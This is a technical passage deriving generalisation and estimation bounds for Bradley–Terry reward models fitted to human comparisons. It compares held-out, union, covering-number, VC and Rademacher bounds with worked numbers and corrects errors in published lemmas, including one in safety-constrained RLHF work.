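The simplest fix is to collect more labels and leave them out of the fitting. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the single-function bound fails for a function fitted to the same data but holds for one fitted to an independent training set. If a developer fits ŵ to n training comparisons and then measures its loss on m held-out comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality applies to ŵ.

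That controls the expected loss of ŵ. Excess loss also depends on L(w*), the best achievable expected loss, which nobody can measure, even on held-out data. The training loss of ŵ is useful here because it is too low, so it can provide a lower limit on L(w*). Since ŵ has the lowest training loss, L̂(ŵ) ≤ L̂(w*), and the sound half of the short proof shows that L̂(w*) is at most slightly above L(w*). L(w*) is therefore at least the training loss of ŵ minus a small allowance.

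Two events are enough, each with failure probability δ/2:

- L(ŵ) ≤ held-out loss of ŵ + R · √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))
- L(w*) ≥ training loss of ŵ − R · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

Subtracting gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ŵ) − L(w*) ≤ (held-out loss of ŵ − training loss of ŵ) + R · √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)) + R · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With 10,000 training and 2,000 held-out comparisons in the running example, the Hoeffding terms are

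2 × √(3.689 / 4,000) = 0.061 and 2 × √(3.689 / 20,000) = 0.027,

or 0.088 together. Suppose that the training loss is 0.560 and the held-out loss 0.575. The expected loss of ŵ is then at most 0.636, and no allowed vector has an expected loss below 0.533. The excess loss is at most 0.103.

If the developer holds out as many comparisons as are used for training, the Hoeffding terms add up to 2t, the same as the short proof's bound. The short proof leaves out the difference between held-out and training loss, which the developer can measure. This difference is small when ŵ has learned mostly real regularities and large when ŵ has memorised its training labels.

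In the coin-flip example with a million directions, 1,000 training comparisons, 1,000 held-out ones and the untouched weights at zero, the repaired bound is about 0.74, which is valid but seems very loose next to the actual excess loss of 0.0004. However, no valid method could certify a small excess loss from these comparisons, because a population with a much larger excess loss can produce nearly indistinguishable data. In this second population, every direction has a correct answer that all raters give, and the correct answers are as haphazard as coin flips. A sample of 1,000 different directions with one label each looks the same in both populations, and the held-out loss is about 0.693 in both. Only an occasional repeated direction could reveal the difference. Yet in the second population w* has an expected loss of 0.127, so the excess loss of ŵ is 0.566.

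The developer has to judge how to divide the labels. Splitting 12,000 comparisons evenly would lower the Hoeffding terms from 0.088 to 0.070, but it would leave only 6,000 for fitting and probably produce a worse ŵ. The developer can also reduce the held-out term by replacing B with the length of ŵ, which is a known vector there. If ŵ has length 1.2, the term falls from 0.061 to 0.036. Someone who needs only an upper limit on the expected loss of ŵ, without a comparison to w*, can assign the whole failure probability to the held-out event. The limit is then the held-out loss plus 0.055.

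The held-out guarantee no longer applies as stated if the held-out comparisons influence the choice of vector. A developer who fits ten vectors with different settings and keeps the one with the lowest held-out loss repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale. The correction for ten vectors is small. Dividing the held-out event's failure probability among them raises its term from 0.061 to 0.077. The guarantee also does not cover a vector refitted on all 12,000 comparisons after the test, even though that vector may well be better than the one tested.

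### Selection and testing in a safety constraint

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this separation to a whole language model. They fit two Bradley–Terry models to human comparisons, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. They then search for a language model with high reward whose average cost stays below a threshold.

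The method first splits the data into a candidate-selection part and a safety-test part. Using only the candidate-selection part, it trains the language model to raise the reward under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit. The resulting candidate then generates responses to the safety-test prompts, the cost model scores them, and the method computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is low enough, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

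The pessimism compensates for repeated evaluation on the selection data, which makes a candidate look safer than it is. The same bias invalidates the short proof. Chittepu and colleagues set the strength of the pessimism by trial and error. This does not affect their guarantee that the method returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, because the proof uses only the test. If the pessimism is too weak, candidates fail the test more often.

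The main version of the test uses Student's t, which is exact only when the average cost follows a normal distribution. An appendix gives a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which instead requires the cost to be bounded. With the 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1 used in the experiments, Hoeffding's inequality would add 0.017 times the range of the cost to the measured average.

One experiment repeated the whole procedure 30 times with resampled training sets of 1,000, and the procedure never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, that would happen only about 4% of the time. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so these runs do not show whether the test catches unsafe models. A second experiment used 72,000 training samples and the 4,000 test prompts, with only one run at each of five increasingly strict thresholds. The method returned a safe model at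 all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a held-out test, produced an unsafe model at the two strictest.

"Safe" here means safe according to the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues fitted that model to a finite number of comparisons, and the test assumes the model's scores are correct, so the guarantee does not cover errors in the cost model. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) instead gives a guarantee about the true, unobserved reward. Its algorithm uses only a preference data set and has at most probability δ of returning a policy that is worse than the initial one under that reward. Tse and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks.

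A held-out bound is also available only after the labels are collected and the vector is fitted. Its largest component may be the difference between held-out and training loss, which is unknown until then. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* calls the held-out bound as tight as any bound could get, but objects that it gives only evidence that a model predicts well on new data, not a reason why. This objection matters in practice to a developer deciding how many comparisons to buy, who needs a guarantee before any labels exist. Such a guarantee has to cover every vector that ŵ might turn out to be.

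## Proofs that hold for every weight vector at once

A uniform bound covers ŵ however the data select it, because it holds for every allowed weight vector. It is an upper limit on the largest gap between expected and empirical loss,

G = max |L(w) − L̂(w)| over all w of length at most B.

### From the largest gap to excess loss

The short proof correctly starts by showing that the excess loss is at most the sum of the gaps at ŵ and w*. Neither gap can exceed G, so the excess loss is at most 2G.

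Many proofs stop there, but only the gap at ŵ needs a uniform bound. Since w* does not depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality for a single vector bounds the gap at w*. Let g be a bound on the gap at every allowed vector and t the bound for one fixed vector, each with failure probability δ/2. The excess loss is then at most g + t. In the running example with 10,000 comparisons, t is 0.027, so only g remains to be found.

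### A finite list of candidates

Suppose the developer will pick the best of N weight vectors written down before the labels arrive. For each of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nt²/R²) that the gap reaches t. By the union bound, the probability that any of the N gaps reaches t is at most N times that. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for t gives

largest gap ≤ R · √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)).

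The only change from the bound for one vector is the N inside the logarithm. With a million candidates, ln(2N/δ) is ln 40,000,000 = 17.50 instead of 3.689, and with 10,000 comparisons the bound is

2 × √(17.50 / 20,000) = 0.059,

about twice the 0.027 for a single vector. Every tenfold increase in N adds 2.3 to the logarithm. For a gap of 0.01, that means 46,000 more comparisons each time, from 74,000 for one candidate to 350,000 for a million. The excess loss of the chosen candidate, measured against the best one on the list, is at most 0.059 + 0.027 = 0.086 with 10,000 comparisons.

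The argument uses only the range of the candidates' losses, so it can cover even every weight vector that a computer can store. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so there are at most 65,536ᵈ vectors of d such weights, and ln N is at most 11.1d. The bound is then 0.086 for three features and 0.47 for 100. N enters the bound only through its logarithm, but N grows exponentially with the number of features, so the number of comparisons needed still grows in proportion to d.

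### A grid over the ball of weights

Counting 16-bit vectors is wasteful because it treats two vectors that differ only in the last binary digit as unrelated candidates, even though their losses are nearly equal. The logistic loss, as a function of w·x, has a slope between −1 and 1. If w and v are at most ε apart, then w·x and v·x differ by at most ε by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the losses of w and v on any comparison also differ by at most ε. Both L and L̂ therefore change by at most ε between v and w, and the gap at w is at most the gap at v plus 2ε.

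It is enough, then, to apply the union bound to an ε-cover, a finite set of vectors such that every allowed vector lies within ε of one of them. To see how many vectors this takes, build the set one vector at a time, adding any allowed vector that is more than ε from all those already chosen. When no such vector is left, the set is an ε-cover. Now draw a ball of radius ε/2 around each member. These balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius B + ε/2. Since volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, their number is at most

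((B + ε/2) / (ε/2))ᵈ = (1 + 2B/ε)ᵈ.

The smallest possible size of an ε-cover is the covering number. Putting its logarithm into the finite-list bound gives

G ≤ R · √((d · ln(1 + 2B/ε) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)) + 2ε.

For 100 features and ε = 0.01, ln(1 + 2B/ε) is ln 401 = 5.994. With 10,000 comparisons the bound is

2 × √((599.4 + 3.7) / 20,000) + 0.02 = 0.37.

The grid has at most about 10²⁶⁰ points. Switching to the best spacing, near 0.015, lowers the bound by only 0.002. With about 3,270 features, the bound reaches 2, the full range of the loss, and is therefore vacuous.

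*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) uses a grid at the step where the short proof goes wrong. In its setting, a person labels single actions as good or bad instead of comparing two. A function f gives the probability of the label "good" for each action in each situation, and the method fits f to the labels by least squares. Kong and Yang first apply Hoeffding's inequality to a fixed f, then take a union bound over a grid with spacing 1/n, extend the result to every f in the class, and only then substitute the fitted function. With that spacing, the rounding errors on all n labels add up to no more than a constant.

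Their algorithm chooses all the actions to ask about before the person answers, so the answers can still be independent. The result is also stronger than a bound on G would give, because the random term in their proof is proportional to the distance between the fitted f and the true one and so shrinks as the fit improves. The average squared error over the labelled actions therefore falls roughly like 1/n instead of 1/√n. This requires the class to contain the true probabilities, an assumption that Hoeffding's inequality alone does not need.

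### Vapnik and Chervonenkis

The grid argument needs a loss that changes gradually with w. The error rate, the share of comparisons on which the reward model picks the wrong response, can jump because a tiny change in w can reverse a prediction. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a way to prove uniform bounds for such yes-or-no quantities, in Russian in 1968 and in English in 1971.

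The proof uses an imagined second sample of n comparisons. If the error rate of some weight vector w on the first sample is far from its expected value, then it is probably also far from its error rate on the second. Both samples come from the same distribution, so randomly swapping comparisons between them changes no probabilities. The 2n comparisons can then be held fixed, so that only the swaps are random. The infinitely many weight vectors produce only finitely many patterns of predictions on these 2n comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the swaps for each pattern, and the union bound combines the results over all patterns.

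The number of patterns depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of comparisons on which the class can produce every possible pattern of predictions, and for linear rewards with d features it is at most d. Linear rewards therefore produce at most (em/d)ᵈ patterns on m comparisons, where m is at least d. With 100 features and 20,000 comparisons, this bound is about 10²⁷⁴, compared with roughly 10⁶⁰²¹ patterns without any restriction.

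Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, prove a bound of this type for groups of k reward models. They want the share of models that prefer a response to match the share of people who prefer it, and their loss is the squared difference between the two shares. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap for any such group is at most

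√(2d′ ln(en/d′) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), where d′ = 20(d + 1)k · ln(2(d + 1)k).

For a single linear reward with 100 features, d′ is about 10,700, and the formula gives 1.42 at n = 10,000. The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous at that sample size. It falls below 1 at about 58,000 comparisons and below 0.1 at about 18 million. Much of the excess comes from d′, which is over 100 times the number of features because the proof passes through a chain of function classes and loses a constant factor. The theorem still establishes that a finite amount of data suffices for a fixed k and d. It also holds for weights of any length, since this loss depends only on the order of the rewards.

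### Rademacher complexity

The idea of a second sample also leads to a bound that involves no counting. Let s₁, …, sₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions f_w is

E[max over w of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ f_w(zᵢ)],

where zᵢ is the i-th comparison. It measures how closely the best function in the class can follow pure noise. For a class with only one function it is zero, because the signs average out.

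The proof begins with the largest one-sided gap, max (L(w) − L̂(w)), over all weight vectors w. Replacing one comparison with another changes L̂(w) by at most R/n for every w, so it changes this maximum by at most R/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of independent draws that changes by a bounded amount when one draw is replaced. It implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the maximum exceeds its mean by at most R · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). Because the inequality applies to the maximum as a single random quantity, this step needs no union bound over weight vectors.

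The second sample serves to bound the mean. L(w) is the mean of the empirical loss on a fresh sample, and the maximum of a mean is at most the mean of the maximum. The mean one-sided gap is therefore at most

E[max over w of (1/n) Σᵢ (ℓ′ᵢ(w) − ℓᵢ(w))],

where ℓᵢ(w) and ℓ′ᵢ(w) are the losses of w on the i-th comparisons of the two samples. Swapping those two comparisons reverses the sign of the i-th term without changing its distribution, so we can multiply each term by sᵢ. Taking the maximum separately for the two samples then gives at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

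The next step replaces the losses by reward differences. Fix every sign except one and average over its two values. Apart from the factor 1/n, the result is half the maximum, over pairs of vectors w and v, of

A(w) + A(v) + loss at w − loss at v,

where A collects the terms for the other comparisons. The loss has a slope of at most 1, so the difference in losses is at most the absolute difference between w·x and v·x. The absolute value can go, because exchanging w and v leaves A(w) + A(v) unchanged. This is the original expression with w·x in place of the loss. Repeating the step for every comparison shows that the losses have no greater complexity than the reward differences. (The label y only flips the sign of w·x, which a random sign absorbs.)

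For linear rewards, the sum (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ w·xᵢ is largest when w has length B and points in the same direction as Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ. Its value is then B/n times the length of Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ. The square of that length is Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² plus cross terms sᵢsⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ, which have mean zero, so its mean is at most n. The mean length is therefore at most √n, and the Rademacher complexity is at most B/√n.

Putting the steps together, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

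L(w) − L̂(w) ≤ 2B/√n + R · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) for every allowed w.

With 10,000 comparisons this is 0.040 + 0.027 = 0.067. The same argument applies to gaps in the other direction, so G is at most 0.067 with probability at least 0.95. The excess loss of ŵ is at most 0.067 + 0.027 = 0.094. The formula does not include the number of features.

### Comparing the bounds

The table gives the limit on the largest gap for 10,000 comparisons, B = 2 and δ = 0.05. The grid spacing is 0.01.

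| Vectors covered, and method | 3 features | 100 features | 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector fixed in advance | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| A million candidates, union bound | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| All vectors of 16-bit weights, union bound | 0.086 | 0.47 | 3.01 |
| The whole ball, grid | 0.086 | 0.37 | 2.24 |
| The whole ball, Rademacher complexity | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

The difference is even larger in the number of comparisons required. With 100 features, the grid argument needs about 22 million comparisons to guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 for every weight vector, even with the best spacing. Rademacher complexity gives the same guarantee with 451,000, and a guarantee for one fixed vector needs 74,000.

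The grid bound is so much larger because the union bound adds up failure probabilities as if no data set could mislead about two grid points at once. But a sample that makes one vector look too good does the same for its neighbours, and to some extent for every vector pointing roughly the same way. In the Rademacher calculation, the noise enters only through the single vector Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ. With more features the noise spreads over more directions, but its typical length is still at most √n, and w can point in only one direction. (With a single feature there is little to gain, and a fine grid actually gives the smaller bound, 0.051.)

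This independence from dimension depends on the limits on length. If each weight could lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the complexity in the coin-flip example with a million directions and 1,000 comparisons would rise from 0.063 to almost 2, and the bound would rightly be vacuous. The length of x matters just as much. A developer who adds features without rescaling them usually makes x longer. If 100 features can each differ by up to 1, x can have length 10, and the bound becomes 0.67.

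The Rademacher bound is itself loose. In the coin-flip example with the limit on the whole vector, the gap at ŵ was 0.031, a quarter of 2B/√n = 0.126. One factor of 2 comes from taking the maximum separately for the two samples. The other comes from allowing the logistic loss a slope of 1, when its slope near w = 0 is 1/2.

The developer must also fix B before seeing the labels. To choose B afterwards from ten values, the developer can apply the bound to each value with a tenth of the failure probability, which raises the bound at B = 2 from 0.067 to 0.075.

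### From a uniform bound to errors in the reward

Pukdee and colleagues use Rademacher complexity to bound the error of the learned reward itself. Their theorem covers any class of reward functions with values between −b and b, including neural networks. It holds when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward belongs to the class.

The proof bounds the excess loss by 2G and then uses the curvature of the logistic loss. When reward differences lie between −2b and 2b, the second derivative of the loss is at least c = σ(2b)(1 − σ(2b)). The excess loss is therefore at least proportional to c times the mean squared error in the reward differences, over the pairs that raters compared. A last step carries the result over to the pairs on which the developer wants to use the reward. It divides by a number λ, the connectivity, which is small if two rewards in the class can nearly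 agree on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. Up to a constant factor, the mean squared error on the test pairs is at most

(1 / (λc)) · (Rademacher complexity + M · √(ln(2/δ) / n)),

where M = ln(1 + exp(2b)) is the largest possible loss.

Pukdee and colleagues also turn this into a guarantee about ranking. If the error in a reward difference is smaller than the true difference, the learned reward ranks the two responses correctly. For the same error, a population is therefore easier to rank when most true differences are large.

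The theorem is more useful for the form of its bound than for the numbers it gives. In the running example, with the constants from the proof, 10,000 comparisons, and test pairs distributed like the training pairs, the bound on the squared error is about 25. The squared error can never exceed 16, because the differences that two allowed rewards assign to the same pair are at most 4 apart. The bound falls below 1 only at about six million comparisons.

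Real data makes λ much smaller. In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues fitted linear rewards to the 4,096 frozen internal features of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets. They then computed a version of λ that equals 1 when the training and test distributions are identical. For UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and responses, it was 0.0009, even though the test comparisons also came from UltraFeedback. Dividing by 0.0009 makes the limit more than a thousand times larger. Yet the reward model trained on those comparisons agreed with 82% of the test labels, which came from another reward model.

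The Rademacher bound on the loss is more useful for this model because it does not involve λ or c. Pukdee and colleagues report a reward margin of 11.3 for the model. If this is an average reward difference, some differences are at least that large, and the class must allow for them. Both parts of the bound grow in proportion to the largest difference allowed, so 0.067 becomes at least 0.38. A reward model that gives every response the same reward has an expected loss of 0.693. The bound could guarantee a lower loss than that only if the training loss were below about 0.31, and the guarantee would then be weak but not vacuous.

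### Neural networks

When the whole network is trained, the class of rewards is much larger than a ball of weight vectors, but the true reward may still lie outside it. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure excess loss against the true reward and bound it by 2G plus an approximation error, the excess loss of the best network in the class.

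Luo and colleagues return to the grid argument to bound G. They apply Hoeffding's inequality to one fixed network, take a union bound over a cover with spacing 1/n, and extend the result to all networks in the class. The logarithm of the covering number, which was d · ln(1 + 2B/ε) for linear rewards, is now roughly the number of parameters times the network's depth times a logarithmic factor. A larger network has a smaller approximation error but a larger G. They balance the two by keeping the width fixed and letting the depth grow with the number of comparisons.

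Their assumptions describe a simpler problem than scoring a chatbot's responses:

- Every prompt has the same finite list of possible responses, and a prompt is a point in a d-dimensional cube, drawn from a distribution with a density.
- The true reward of each response is a smooth function of the prompt. A number β measures the smoothness and is roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded.
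- The comparisons connect all the responses well enough, so that no response is almost absent from the data.
- The fitted network attains the highest likelihood in its class. The theorem does not consider whether a training algorithm would find it.

Under these assumptions, the mean squared error of the learned reward falls at least as fast as n to the power −β/(d + 2β), apart from logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and β = 2, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the guaranteed error takes 128 times as many comparisons. For d = 100, the exponent is −1/52, and it takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times as many. Under the Rademacher bound for linear rewards, halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many comparisons in any dimension. Assuming only smoothness requires far more data in high dimensions because a smooth function of 100 variables can vary independently in an enormous number of regions.

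Luo and colleagues also bound the regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response that the learned reward ranks first. The exponent in this bound depends on how clear people's preferences are. With d = 10 and β = 2, it ranges from −1/21, when the best response may be barely better than the next, to nearly −1/7, when the best response is almost always better by a clear margin.

The networks in the theorem are also impractically large. Luo and colleagues ran simulations with d = 10 and 16,384 training comparisons. With these values and β = 2, the theorem requires a network about a million units wide and 48,384 layers deep. The simulated networks were 4 to 4,096 units wide and 3 to 13 layers deep. For one with width 64 and depth 4, the covering-number formula bounds G by a little over 20, but the loss in that simulation varies over a range of only 4. As the theory predicts, regret fell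 as the simulated networks grew, then rose for the largest ones. However, it stayed close to its minimum over a broad range of sizes.

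## Proofs about the distance between the learned and the true weights

A uniform bound limits how much worse ŵ predicts than w*. It limits the distance between the two weight vectors only if the loss rises noticeably as w moves away from w*, and that depends on the size of the rewards.

In an example with a single feature, x = 1 on every comparison and the weight can be at most 10. If raters choose between responses at random, w* is 0, and a weight of 2 has an excess loss of 0.434. If w* is 10, raters pick the first response 99.995% of the time, and a weight of 8 has an excess loss of 0.0002. Both weights are off by 2, but the excess loss is about 2,000 times smaller in the second case.

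### Curvature

The curvature that Pukdee and colleagues used is the second derivative of the logistic loss as a function of t = w·x. It equals 1 / (2 + exp(t) + exp(−t)), which falls from 1/4 at t = 0 towards zero on either side. Since reward differences lie between −B and B, the second derivative is never below

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(B) + exp(−B)),

which is 0.105 in the running example.

Write Δ for the error ŵ − w*, and measure its size by

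‖Δ‖_Σ = √(ΔᵀΣΔ).

Since ΔᵀΣΔ is the average of (Δ·x)², this norm is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences over the compared pairs.

On comparison i, the second derivative of the loss along the line from w to w + Δ is at least γ(Δ·xᵢ)². Averaging over the comparisons and integrating twice gives

L̂(w + Δ) ≥ L̂(w) + ∇L̂(w)·Δ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ.

This property is called strong convexity in the Σ norm. The loss lies above each of its tangents by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance. The expected loss has the same property if Σ is the average over the whole distribution of pairs. At w* it doesn't slope downwards towards any allowed vector, so the excess loss is at least (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ, and

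‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ √(2 × excess loss / γ).

With 10,000 comparisons, the Rademacher argument limits the excess loss to 0.094. The error in the reward differences is then at most √(0.188/0.105) = 1.34, which is large for rewards that differ by at most 2. This error bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4), because it depends on the square root of the loss bound, which shrinks like n^(−1/2). Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons. A million comparisons would lower it to 0.42, and reaching 0.1 would take about 320 million.

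### Two more errors in a published lemma

In Lemma 1 of Elahi and colleagues, the distance between the learned and true weights falls like n^(−1/2). The proof gets this rate from a loss gap of the same order only because it omits a square. The appendix defines strong convexity with the squared norm, but the step that bounds the distance uses the norm itself.

The example of 20 raters shows that this step is invalid. In that example, L̂(w*) is 0.526 and L̂(ŵ) is 0.500, a difference of 0.026. Half of γ times the squared distance is 0.015, which is smaller than the difference, as it must be. But γ times the unsquared distance is 0.057, which is larger. A smaller constant would not fix the step, because the loss difference shrinks like the square of the distance and eventually drops below any fixed multiple of the distance. If we restore the square and replace Hoeffding's inequality at ŵ with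 a valid bound, their argument gives a rate of n^(−1/4).

The lemma also divides by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is always zero, although Elahi and colleagues assume it is positive. Their model has a block of d weights for each of the K scores, and the probability of score i is proportional to exp(wᵢ·φ), where φ holds the features of the trajectory. Adding the same vector a to every block multiplies all K exponentials by exp(a·φ), so the probabilities don't change. Σ is built from differences between blocks, so multiplying it by any vector of the form (a, a, …, a) gives zero. It therefore has at least d zero eigenvalues whatever the trajectories are, and the stated bound is infinite.

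The repair is to require that the K blocks add up to zero. Subtracting the average block puts any weights into this form without changing a probability, and it cannot make the vector longer. For errors of this form,

‖Δ‖²_Σ = (2/K) Σⱼ ΔⱼᵀSΔⱼ,

where S is the average of φ times its transpose. The smallest eigenvalue that matters is then 2/K times that of S, which is positive as soon as the trajectories' features span all d directions. Elahi and colleagues mention regularisation as a remedy for a singular Σ. A penalty on the squared length does enforce the zero sum, because the average block adds length and does nothing for the fit.

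### The gradient at w*

A better proof recovers the rate n^(−1/2) by working with the slope of the empirical loss. Zhu and colleagues use it for their estimation lemma. Suppose that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with weights w*, and hold the compared pairs fixed so that only the labels are random. Let pᵢ = σ(w*·xᵢ) be the probability that the rater prefers the first response in pair i. Let ξᵢ be 1 − pᵢ if the rater does so and −pᵢ otherwise, which makes its mean zero. Define the noise vector

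u = (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ.

Differentiating the loss shows that the gradient of L̂ at w* is −u. Since w* does not depend on the labels, u is an average of independent, mean-zero terms, so concentration inequalities apply to it directly.

The same vector determines the gap at every other w. The logistic loss can be rewritten as

log(1 + exp(−yt)) = log(exp(t/2) + exp(−t/2)) − yt/2,

so the label enters only through a term that is linear in t. It follows that L(w) − L̂(w) = u·w for every w, where L now means the expected loss over fresh labels for the same pairs. With the 20 raters, u is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, which is why the gap there was 0.1 times w. However ŵ depends on the labels, it can exploit the noise only through u.

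The distance bound takes three steps. First, ŵ minimises L̂ over the ball of allowed vectors, so L̂ cannot slope downwards from ŵ towards w*, which means that ∇L̂(ŵ)·Δ ≤ 0. Second, strong convexity makes the slope in the direction Δ rise by at least γ‖Δ‖²_Σ between w* and ŵ. Since the slope at w* is −u·Δ, this gives

γ‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ u·Δ.

Third, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, u·Δ is at most ‖u‖_Σ⁻¹ · ‖Δ‖_Σ, where the first factor is √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u). One factor of ‖Δ‖_Σ cancels, leaving

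‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ ‖u‖_Σ⁻¹ / γ.

This cancellation improves the rate because the right-hand side now shrinks with Δ, whereas in the earlier argument it was a fixed loss gap. For the 20 raters, the bound is 0.1/0.105 = 0.95, and the actual distance is 0.539.

The last step is to bound the noise. The ξᵢ form a vector with n entries, and the squared norm of u is 1/n times the squared length of that vector's projection onto the d-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of feature values. Each ξᵢ has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/4, and the projection keeps only d of the n directions. The mean of the squared norm is therefore at most d/(4n).

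For a high-probability statement, note that each ξᵢ lies in an interval of width 1, so Hoeffding's lemma applies with R = 1. An inequality that Hsu, Kakade and Zhang published in 2012 extends the exponential method from sums to squared lengths. With probability at least 1 − δ, it gives

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ (1/(2γ)) · √((d + 2√(d ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

Apart from constants, this is √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) divided by γ, as in the lemma of Zhu and colleagues. The proof needs no union bound over weight vectors. For three features, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the expression in the outer brackets is 3 + 6.00 + 5.99 = 14.99, and the bound is

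4.76 × √(14.99 / 10,000) = 0.184,

compared with 1.34 from the loss bound. Getting it down to 0.1 takes 34,000 comparisons instead of 320 million.

Zhu and colleagues also allow Σ to be singular. They add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to it, which adds a term λB² under the square root, and they shrink λ as n grows to keep the same rate. Their lemma misstates the constant γ. It uses exp(LB), where L bounds the feature length of a single response. The correct term is exp(2LB), as in their proof, because the difference between two such feature vectors can have length 2L. For L = 1 and B = 2, the correction lowers γ from 0.105 to 0.018.

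The same argument rescues the form of Elahi and colleagues' lemma. For K-level scores with the zero-sum rule, the mean squared norm of the noise vector is at most (K − 1)d/(2n). Their own curvature constant, exp(−4B)/2, still applies. The distance therefore does fall like n^(−1/2), with extra factors for d and K, and nobody has to apply Hoeffding's inequality at ŵ. (This treats the trajectories as fixed. In their algorithm, later trajectories depend on earlier scores, which takes a further argument.)

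The lemma's constants can make its bound too large to be useful. For K = 2, B = 2 and 10,000 episodes, the formula bounds the distance by at least 828 even if the smallest eigenvalue is 1, yet no two allowed vectors are more than 4 apart. Elahi and colleagues acknowledge that the constants can be large in practice, and in their experiments they use a width proportional to 1/√n that omits them.

### From reward differences to weights

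Some weights can be inaccurate even when the error in the Σ norm is small, because the ordinary distance can be 1/√κ times as large, where κ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. In the running example, the eigenvalues of Σ add up to at most 1, so κ is at most 1/d. If the comparisons cover three features equally well, the limit of 0.184 on reward differences becomes a limit of 0.32 on the distance between the weights. With 100 features covered equally well, the limit rises from 0.56 to 5.6, which is more than the largest possible distance of 4.

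With many features, even the bound on reward differences becomes too loose to be useful, and a cruder argument from the gradient gives a tighter one. Since ‖Δ‖ is at most 4, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits u·Δ to 4‖u‖. With 10,000 comparisons, ‖u‖ is at most 0.016 with probability at least 0.95, for any number of features. So γ‖Δ‖²_Σ is at most 0.065, and the root-mean-square error in reward differences is at most 0.78. The table gives the limits on this error for 10,000 comparisons, B = 2 and δ = 0.05.

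| Argument | 3 features | 100 features | 4,096 features | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bound on the loss, then curvature | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 | n^(−1/4) |
| Gradient at w*, Σ norm | 0.18 | 0.56 | 3.13 | n^(−1/2) |
| Gradient at w*, ordinary length | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | n^(−1/4) |

The first row averages over the whole distribution of pairs, and the others average over the pairs in the data. With more than about 215 features, the last row gives the tightest bound at this sample size.

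If the raters do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, ξᵢ may have a non-zero mean for a particular pair. Much of the argument still holds if the pairs are random as well as the labels. The gradient of the expected loss at w* is zero if w* lies inside the ball, so the noise still averages to zero over pairs and labels together. But the variance can be up to four times larger, and the proof must also bound the difference between the sample and population versions of Σ.

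### Excess loss of order d/n

The gradient argument also improves the bound on excess loss. Since the gap at w is u·w,

L(ŵ) − L(w*) = [L̂(ŵ) − L̂(w*)] + u·Δ.

By strong convexity, the difference in brackets is at most −(γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ. The last term is at most ‖u‖_Σ⁻¹ · ‖Δ‖_Σ. Their sum is a downward parabola in ‖Δ‖_Σ, so whatever the distance is, the excess loss cannot exceed the highest point of the parabola, ‖u‖²_Σ⁻¹ / (2γ). With probability at least 1 − δ,

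L(ŵ) − L(w*) ≤ (d + 2√(d ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)) / (8γn).

For three features and 10,000 comparisons this is 0.0018, about a fiftieth of the 0.094 from the uniform bound. Halving it takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many, which statisticians call a fast rate. A uniform bound cannot achieve this rate because the gap at a typical vector of length 2 is of order n^(−1/2). Excess loss involves only the difference between the gaps at ŵ and w*, which is smaller because these two vectors are close together.

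The rate cannot be improved for this estimator. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) recalls the classical result that, when the model is correct, 2n times the excess loss approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of d squared independent standard normal variables) as n grows with everything else fixed. The mean of this distribution is d, so the excess loss averages about d/(2n). For three features and 10,000 comparisons, the limiting distribution puts the excess loss below 0.00039 with probability 0.95. The finite-sample bound is between four and five times that, which is close for a guarantee of this kind. The classical result does not have this extra factor, but it does not specify how large n must be before it applies.

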